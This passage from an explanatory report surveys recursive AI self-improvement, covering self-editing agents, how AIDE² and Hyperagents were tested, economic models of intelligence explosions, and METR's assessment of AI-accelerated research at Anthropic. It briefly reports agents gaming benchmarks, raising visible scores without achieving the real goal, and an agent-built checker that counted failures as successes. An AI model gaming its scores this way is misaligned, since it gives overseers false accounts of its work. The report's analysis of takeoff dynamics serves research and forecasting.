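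In 100 rounds, the typical hyperagent's score on predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.710. The starting score is misleading, because the original agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. On a second task, designing rewards to train a simulated robot, the typical hyperagent's score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

The improvers also wrote tools to help them make improvements. One built a program to record scores and check whether recent versions were getting better. Another kept notes on why earlier changes had worked or failed. In one note, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh and that version 64 was better balanced, and it suggested combining them. These notes are explicit knowledge about how to improve an agent, and later versions can read and revise them.

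AIDE², from the company Weco AI, improves agents that do AI research, such as training models and speeding up algorithms. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the system proposed 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that people had developed over two years. Every version had the same budget for each task, so the gains did not come from a larger budget. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

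The final agent matched or beat the human-designed agent on four other benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the run. It also cheated less on a separate set of tasks, where the share of attempts that raised the visible score without achieving the real goal fell from 55 to 32 percent. It may have helped that the agent never saw the scores used to decide which rewrites to keep.

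AIDE² is less self-referential than it sounds, because the human-designed agent proposed all the rewrites, and they improved a different agent.

Some later systems have much higher scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that solved 78.3 percent of a 60-task SWE-bench subset, compared with 56.7 percent for the Huxley machine. But the two systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which was better at improving itself.

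### Better at tasks, or better at improving agents?

A rising score doesn't show that the improver itself got better. Luo and colleagues propose two tests of whether it did. They designed the tests for robots, but the same logic applies to software.

The first test is for an improver that has spent several rounds editing agents and has kept notes on what worked. It compares the improver with and without those notes. Both versions start with the same agent, have the same budget, and work on failures that neither has seen. The improver passes if it produces better agents with the notes than without them.

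The second test asks whether the better improver can use what it has learned to improve itself again. It revises itself once with its notes and once without them, and each revised improver then produces agents:

```
Test 1:  agents from the improver with notes
           > agents from the improver without notes

Test 2:  agents from the revision made with notes
           > agents from the revision made without notes
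         and
           > agents from the unrevised improver with notes
```

The last comparison prevents an improver from passing by leaving itself unchanged. Together, the tests check whether gains come from learning how to improve rather than from more time, a better starting agent or a stronger language model.

Most researchers have run a simpler comparison between an improver that changes and one that stays as it started. This can show that changing the improver helps, but not which lessons made the difference. Luo and colleagues also describe VERSE, which lets an improver revise its own prompts and tools, and SpecRSI, which trains an improver on records of past searches.

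| System | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Improved agents making the edits, or the original agent making them all | Progress tapered off sooner with the original agent, but the costs were unequal |
| Hyperagents | Editable improver, or original improver throughout | 0.710 against 0 on paper review, 0.372 against 0.213 on robot rewards |
| VERSE | Self-revising improver with tests of its edits, or fixed improver | 41.05% against 39.20%, one run each |
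| SpecRSI | Trained improver, or original improver, on the same program | Gain of 6.9 points against 5.7 |
| AIDE² | Evolved agent proposing the rewrites, or human-designed agent | 0.780 against 0.782, three runs |

Neither the Huxley nor the Red Queen machine has been compared in this way with equal budgets. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the AIDE² result is inconclusive. It suggests that the evolved agent was about as good at improving agents as the human-designed one, but comparing the evolved agent with the simple agent that began the run would show more directly whether it had become better at this.

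The strongest evidence for the first test comes from Hyperagents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took improvers that had worked on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a new subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improvers and gave each 50 attempts to produce a better grader. Starting from the original task agent, the experienced improvers raised the typical score by 0.620, while the original improver achieved no gain. Moving only the experienced task agents to the new subject raised it by 0.100, so most of the benefit came from the improvers.

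This is good evidence that the improvers had learned something general, but the size of the gain may be misleading. The original agent again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An improver that had already solved this problem in another subject would have a large advantage, even if it had learned little else about improving agents.

The advantage also shrank with time. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds, those with experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance.

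No system has passed the full second test. The strongest evidence Luo and colleagues found for it came from the simpler comparison, in the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and VERSE. They found no robot system with evidence that strong.

### Where the loops level off

Improvement usually stops early without a score from outside the language model. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse.

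Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then reviews all its answers. It corrects 5 of the 20 wrong answers but makes 8 of the 80 right ones wrong. Its score falls to 77, even though it corrected a quarter of its mistakes. This can happen when a model is usually right, because most of the answers it reviews are already correct.

Self-review can still help with some things. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine language models, in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than accuracy. Models are also better at checking explicit requirements, such as a word limit, than open-ended reasoning.

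Training a model on its own output can cause a different problem, model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original data. For example, if one sentence in a thousand uses a certain construction, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the construction may never learn it, and its successors can't learn it from that model's output. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite research showing that even a tiny share of model output in the training data can cause collapse, after which adding more data no longer helps.

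Model collapse doesn't directly affect agents that edit only their scaffolds, because the model's weights stay the same. It is also less of a danger when a reliable check filters the model's output. STaR has a model write out its reasoning for many problems, then trains it only on reasoning that led to the right answer. In the newer Absolute Zero, the model also invents the problems, and running code checks the answers. In both cases the model writes its own training material, but correctness is determined by something outside the model.

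A system that builds its own checker can lose this protection. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated robot experiment in which an agent saved a program for recognizing success. The program later counted 699 attempts as successes, but about 91 percent of them were failures. That agent finished with a success rate of 4.6 percent, while two others without the program reached 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

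By 2026, researchers had largely stopped relying on unaided self-correction. Chen and colleagues found that almost every new answer-revising system they surveyed used outside evidence, such as the result of running a program or searching for a fact. They also found that self-improvement was stronger when the check was stronger, with formal proof checkers the strongest and a model's opinion of its own work the weakest. The Red Queen machine also lets the judges improve, but it still needs reliable answers to decide which judge is better. Recent work has therefore extended the loops to more kinds of tasks, but they still need outside information.

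### AlphaEvolve and evolved SAT solvers

Agents can also improve reasoning machinery outside their own scaffolds. This is recursive only if they use the improved machinery to find the next improvement.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to programs and scores those changes with automatic tests. Some of its discoveries sped up the training of Gemini models, so AlphaEvolve helps produce the models that will later propose changes for it.

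The loop is long, since a discovery helps AlphaEvolve only after people adopt it and train a new model. It is also limited, because faster training alone produces the same model sooner. The next model will be better at proposing changes only if the laboratory uses the saved time or computing power to improve it, for example by training it for longer. AlphaEvolve therefore mainly frees up resources, and people decide how much of them to put back into the loop.

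Other agents rewrite SAT solvers. These programs look for a way to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use them for tasks such as checking chip designs and planning schedules. An agent edits a solver's code, tests the solver on a collection of formulas, and keeps changes that let it solve more of them within the time limit.

The agent reasons with a language model, so improving the SAT solver does not improve the agent's own reasoning. After a hundred improvements to the solver, the agent would be no better at finding the next one, except through anything it had learned along the way. The work still looks more like a machine improving its own reasoning than AlphaEvolve's does, because a SAT solver is an inference engine in the ordinary sense.

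An agent could close it by using the solver in its own work, for instance to plan which changes to test. Even then, the benefit would depend on how much of the agent's time the solver took up. If that were 5 percent, making the solver infinitely fast would speed up the agent by only about 5 percent.

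## Whether each improvement makes the next easier or harder

Agents that rewrite their own code tend to improve for a while and then level off. Fixed weights and weak tests explain some of this, but an agent with neither problem could still slow down, because it would find the easy improvements first. It would speed up only if it got better at research faster than the research got harder.

Suppose a system improves in steps. Each step multiplies the speed of its research by s, and also multiplies the work that the next step takes by d. The time for a step is the work divided by the speed, so:

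```
time for next step = time for this step × d / s
```

If the first step takes 12 months and s is 1.5, a modest change in d reverses the outcome:

| | d = 1.3 | d = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Second step | 10.4 months | 13.6 months |
| Tenth step | 3.3 months | 37 months |
| First ten steps together | 5.7 years | 18.7 years |
| All later steps included | Under 90 months | No limit |

Research gets harder with each step in both columns. With d at 1.3, the steps still get shorter because the system's speed grows by more than the difficulty does. With d at 1.7, each step takes longer than the last, but the system keeps improving. In both columns, its research is about 58 times as fast after ten steps as at the start, and only the time taken differs. If people did the research at a constant speed and d were 1.3, the same ten steps would take about 43 years.

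### Why the steps can't keep shrinking

With d at 1.3, the hundredth step would take 22 seconds, and infinitely many steps would fit into 90 months. Like Solomonoff's speed explosion, this acceleration would have to stop. The steps would reach some minimum length, and d would eventually rise above s as the software approached the best possible for its hardware.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time." He proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. If every loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, ability remains finite at every date, even if each loop squares it.

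If training and testing a new version always takes at least a month, the example reaches this limit at the nineteenth step, about seven years in. After that, growth is only exponential, but research speed still grows 1.5-fold every month, or about 130-fold a year.

Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI replaced the slow human steps, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off near some ceiling. He points out that feedback loops in AI take very different amounts of time. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, whereas a better pretraining method takes months to produce results and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The quick loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

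Fast progress could still be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Returns to research

Economists use a smoother version of the same model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it like this, leaving aside a constant:

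```
rate of progress = A^(1 − β) × E^λ
```

A is the quality of AI software, which researchers often measure by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. E is the amount of research labor. The number β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work. The number λ describes how much extra labor helps, so doubling E makes research 2^λ times as fast.

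While people do the research, E grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once software does it, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers each time the software becomes twice as efficient. Every doubling of A then doubles E as well, so s is 2^λ and d is 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Economists usually divide one by the other and call the result the returns to research:

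```
r = λ / β
```

Progress speeds up if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the other two ranges extend well below 1, and one is 0.38 to 2.71.

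Chan and colleagues calculated that at the central estimates, where λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The λ of 1.40 looks odd. Most versions of the model assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With a λ of 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress more than twice as fast. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take about 82 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold speedup would take nearly two years. Progress would still accelerate dramatically, but the difference shows that the pace depends on λ as well as r.

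The data behind the estimates are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting published papers. But language models use techniques that came from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work that improved them. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, they estimated r at about 0.96. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to better software in these estimates may have depended on bigger computers. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

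Whether improvement gets harder also depends on how one measures it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A program that gains 100 points a year multiplies those odds by about 1.8 each year.

### When computing power is scarce

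In the simple model, AI researchers can multiply without needing anything except the software they improve. Real AI research also requires experiments, which use a lot of computing power.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of a laboratory's research spending goes on computing power. In a standard economic formula that weights each input by its share of spending, doubling the researchers without adding computers increases research effort by only 26 percent. With this weighting, the central estimates of r fall by two thirds, from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

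Whether that formula is right depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, which they might do by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. It measures the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, which is above 1 if one can largely replace the other and 0 if extra units of either are useless without more of the other.

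Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at 2.58, which suggests that researchers can replace computing power fairly easily. For their second estimate, they counted experiments near the size of the largest models. These experiments need more computing power as the models grow. This estimate was about zero, which implies that extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments. In that case, progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an intelligence explosion.

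The two estimates use the same 27 observations, and the data don't show which is right. Both also assume that research used a constant fraction of the computing power that went into training, at every company and in every year. Which estimate is right therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to discover and test.

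Even a severe bottleneck could leave room for a large speedup. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example using a formula in which neither computing power nor research labor can fully replace the other. In this example, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers using today's computers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A year's worth of progress would take about 12 days, but progress could not keep accelerating.

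Computing power can also grow, because more capable AI brings in more money to buy computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with feedback between fields of research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields made growth infinite within six years. By Ord's argument, real growth would stop following the equations before it became infinite, but the simulation shows how several weak feedback loops could combine into a strong one.

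### Whether current systems have reached the threshold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to check whether progress is already accelerating by itself. They follow one loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, these models make research more productive, and that research produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these links, and it has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself.

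The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. For self-improvement to sustain itself, those points would have to make research productive enough to improve the algorithms by the same factor again, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

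Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, and 9 percent per point compounds to about a fourfold gain over 16 points. The researchers think the engineers' figure is too high, which would put the true gain per point even further below the threshold.

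But 9 percent is an average, and later points may be worth more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the value of a point is rising. In a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of them wrote that an acceleration might fizzle out but that they could not rule out a long and rapid one.

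They also distinguish narrow ability, which helps improve algorithms, from the broad ability that most of the economy needs. Narrow ability could accelerate on its own because a program can test a faster algorithm in minutes, but this acceleration might be brief. If one part of training runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency, and further progress then depends on other parts that AI may be worse at improving.

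### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Burtsev defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

```
R = χ × a / σ
```

In the ratio R = χa/σ, a is how much a small improvement could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and deployment, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could make later research 6 percent more productive, but only half of that benefit survives. If the improvement also makes further progress 2 percent harder, R is 0.5 × 6 / 2, or 1.5, and its effects grow from one round to the next. If only a quarter of the benefit survives, R is 0.75 and the effects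 shrink each round.

In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing R, because it speeds up both the gains from improvements and the depletion of easy ideas equally. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that improvements are compounding. A laboratory could also cross the threshold without anyone noticing, because growth just above it looks much like growth just below it.

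Delay limits how fast improvements compound. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to benefit later research, the effect of a small improvement can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year, however much the laboratory spends.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, measuring AI ability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the most that current research methods can achieve. He placed broadly competent AI at 0.5 and much more capable AI at 0.8. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach 0.5, a figure he based on surveys of experts.

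| Potential feedback (a) | Is R ever above 1? | Years to reach 0.5 | Further years to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | No | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | Briefly, and only slightly | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | Yes | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | Yes | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured a, χ or σ, so the dates mean little, but comparing the cases is still useful. Even feedback too weak to compound brings 0.8 forward by more than 20 years. Strong feedback shortens the second interval far more than the first, so people might have years to prepare for the first level and months for the second. In every case R eventually falls below 1, because progress gets harder near the limit. A new research method could raise the limit and start another period of rapid progress.

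Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Together they have an R of 1.1, but a company that measured only the effects of its own improvements on its own work would find 0.7.

### Must a recursive process stall or take off?

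Yudkowsky and Hanson debated these dynamics in 2008, before there were estimates of r for AI research. Yudkowsky argued that a process that improves whatever drives it should either soon run down or take off, depending on whether its improvements lead to enough further improvements. Steady growth would require an almost exact balance between these outcomes, and he saw no reason to expect one.

His reasoning is correct if the numbers never change. In the simple model, the steps stay the same length only if d exactly equals s. But his two extremes leave out many outcomes in between. When d is greater than s, the system can still become 58 times as fast in less than two decades, which is too much to call a stall. When d is less than s, the system may accelerate only until it reaches its minimum generation time or runs out of room to improve. If a burst made research a hundred times as fast and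 then leveled off, people living through it would see a takeoff, even if r was above 1 for only a few years.

Hanson disagreed about where ability comes from. He thought a capable mind depends mostly on a huge store of useful contents, such as facts, skills and methods, and only a little on its basic architecture. A few clever changes to the architecture would therefore not let one small project overtake the rest of the world. Contents accumulate piece by piece in many places, and everyone can trade them. Hanson admired Lenat's Cyc project for its emphasis on contents.

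Since then, language models have acquired far more knowledge than Cyc by applying a general learning procedure to text, without anyone entering facts one at a time. A better learning procedure can improve how a system acquires almost everything it knows, so architecture matters more than Hanson expected. His argument also shows only that a system needs many improvements, not that each one makes the next harder to find. If AI can produce contents, it can accumulate them faster as it improves.

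Hanson's view is still part of the debate about data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. AI can produce and check its own data in mathematics and programming, but Chan and colleagues point out that biology may require slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Improving how a system learns helps less when it has to wait for that feedback.

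Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that philosophers and AI researchers have defended explosive growth at length without giving enough support for their assumptions about growth. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he thinks the claim is extraordinary and should be regarded as unlikely until there is extraordinary evidence for it. He also argues that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so new ones take more and more effort to find.

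The objection is strong against Good, who simply asserted that an explosion would follow, and against the proportionality thesis that Chalmers needed. It is weaker against the economic models, which already include rising difficulty. The average β of 1.01 means that each doubling of software quality takes about twice as much work as the one before. Progress accelerates in those models because research labor grows faster than the difficulty does. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* makes the same reply about history, arguing that ideas do get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, and that growth has sped up over the long run.

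Ord explains that the economist Michael Kremer found that growth over the last million years was roughly proportional to the number of people. Much of the acceleration may therefore have come from having more people. If so, the historical record supports explosive growth only to the extent that AI systems and the computers they run on can take the place of additional people.

Thorstad is right that the evidence doesn't establish a long period of explosive growth. Even if r is above 1 today, it could fall below 1 after a few doublings, before systems become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is the scenario he is discussing. But estimates on both sides of 1 don't support great confidence that growth will slow down, either.

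### Solvers and compilers

Past progress in reasoning software gives some idea of how much room it has to improve. In 2020, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran SAT solvers from about twenty years earlier on modern computers, and modern solvers on computers from about twenty years earlier. They concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to the solvers' progress as better hardware, even though hardware improved enormously over those two decades.

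Much of this progress came from better control of the search. Modern solvers choose more carefully which variable to try next, record why a line of search failed, and discard records that are no longer useful. Discarding records is a practical answer to the utility problem that Minton studied in PRODIGY.

Compilers have a less impressive record. In 1998, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting suggested measuring their progress by running programs with the compiler's optimizations on and then off. He assumed that the optimizations made typical programs about four times as fast and that researchers had worked on them for about 36 years. At that rate, compiler research doubles the speed of programs every 18 years, a gain of about 4 percent a year, while hardware was improving by about 60 percent a year. His figures were deliberately rough, and they leave out the benefit of letting people program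 in more convenient languages.

Training methods for language models have improved much faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. The number of people working on the problem also grew rapidly over that period.

These histories give some evidence about d but almost none about s, because people made nearly all the improvements, and a faster SAT solver did little to help them design the next one. The contrast between solvers and compilers fits the difference between control and compilation. An optimizing compiler can only remove wasted work from the method the programmer chose, while better control can avoid most of a search. A system that improved only its compilation would probably run out of large gains much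 sooner than one that also improved how it searches and learns.

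## How much AI now speeds up AI development

At the leading AI laboratories, models now do much of the work of building their successors. Whether a laboratory, taken as a single system, is recursively improving itself depends on how much the models help and whether this help keeps growing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, a small METR team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, putting in about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis.

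Anthropic showed METR its records on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and on reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. METR also saw how much computing power each used, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. It reviewed staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

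METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with clear answers. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

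The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's unreleased models helped raise it from 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration is measurement error, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

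METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. On a simple reading, Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace with AI's help and would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the difference, but thinks that factors other than AI contributed more in late 2025.

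Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Some public evidence supports the doubled pace, but the claim about its cause rests largely on METR's judgement.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. This finding is relevant to the premises about returns and resources, which had the least support in studies of earlier research. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

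### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems, according to Fortune (2026). That share was in the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

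Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because researchers also read, plan experiments and interpret results. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research the extra code represents, in a note with which some colleagues disagreed. In the simplest version, Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half:

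```
gain in research output = (gain in code) ^ (share of time spent coding)
                        = 8 ^ 0.5
                        ≈ 2.8
```

The result is a gain of nearly 3 whether coding is a good or a poor replacement for other work. If it is a good replacement, researchers will spend more of their time coding, so AI needs to have made each hour of coding only about five times as productive to explain the eightfold increase. If it is a poor replacement, researchers will spend less time coding and more on other work, so each hour of coding must have become more than 20 times as productive.

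Problems with counting lines of code matter more. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an early 2025 METR experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long, the real increase is about 4.4 times instead of 8. When Kwa also assumed that AI helps less with the most important code, the estimated gain in research output fell to a factor of about 2.

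Some of the code may also be of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, which nobody would have written by hand. METR (2026) makes the same point about surveys of AI users. People may finish tasks much faster partly because they have taken on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that may add little value.

People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do now, and the models were much weaker, but their mistake is a reason to be careful with staff's own estimates of their speed.

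Allowing for all this, Kwa's central estimate was that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive by the middle of 2026. The laboratory as a whole would speed up by less, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

```
speed of research = (researcher productivity)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45
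```

With computing power held constant, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double its speed.

These estimates use different data than AECI but suggest a similar speedup, so it is less likely that the acceleration results only from how Anthropic scores its models. But they depend on assumptions about researchers' time that Anthropic could test with its own records.

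### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a third kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that AI progress comes mainly from training better predictors of text, so laboratories should track how well their models predict it. The usual measure is loss, or log-perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the text that comes next.

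OpenAI measured 13 models on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

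AI may have helped OpenAI find better methods. A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI solved its long-standing problem with scaling up pretraining, applied two years of ideas at once, and then used computing power it hadn't been able to use well before. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. One of its leaders described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together.

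If OpenAI was drawing on stored ideas and spare computing power, loss would fall steeply without any help from AI, then more slowly once these ran out. The data can't rule out this explanation because the steep part of the record covers less than a year and only a few models.

Loss also fails to measure much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A laboratory could therefore make its models much better at research without changing their loss.

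The reverse may be happening too. The loss of OpenAI's models broke sharply from its earlier trend in 2026, while two indexes of model capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss doesn't measure.

Comparing laboratories is harder still, because each divides text into pieces, called tokens, in its own way. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.5. If one model splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.5. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look better in a simple comparison of loss per token.

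### A one-off speed-up or compounding

If AI really has doubled Anthropic's pace, that pace might hold or keep rising, and the two outcomes would soon differ greatly. The table shows how long ten years' worth of progress at the old pace would take if Anthropic now moves twice as fast and each further two years' worth of progress raises its pace by a given amount.

| After each two years' worth of progress, the pace | Time for ten years' worth |
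|---|---|
| stays the same | 5 years |
| rises by 20 percent | 3.6 years |
| doubles | 1.9 years |

Only the last two rows are compounding. A score that has risen quickly for a year fits all three.

AI may not have caused the first doubling. In 2024, laboratories began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up around that time on three of its four measures of ability. The fourth, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

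The blogger nostalgebraist uses this history to question METR's explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* analyzes each laboratory's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each was roughly constant before and after its doubling. Progress in the industry's best scores did not speed up twice. Anthropic may therefore have gained from reasoning training later than OpenAI did, with little contribution from AI systems doing research.

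This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 that METR got when it included all developers, and METR's view that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025. But METR thinks AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current speed, and some of its reasons are in the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The public scores are too few and too noisy to settle the disagreement.

Another possibility is a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and found that, with that jump included, a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one fits quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination.

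More scores would help show whether progress is accelerating, though slowly. In METR's graph, Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year. Over the next six months, they would gain 14.5 points if the pace stays the same, or about 17.3 if it is doubling every year. That gap of less than 3 points would be hard to interpret, because two versions of what seems to be the same model already differ by more than 1.5. After a full year, the gains would be 29 and 42 points, which would be much easier to tell apart.

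A laboratory could find an answer sooner from its own records. The most direct test would be to give some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much each team's work improved the next model. If the newest model's advantage grew with every generation, the improvements would be feeding back into research. If each new model gave about the same advantage over using no AI, the laboratory would have had a one-off speed-up.

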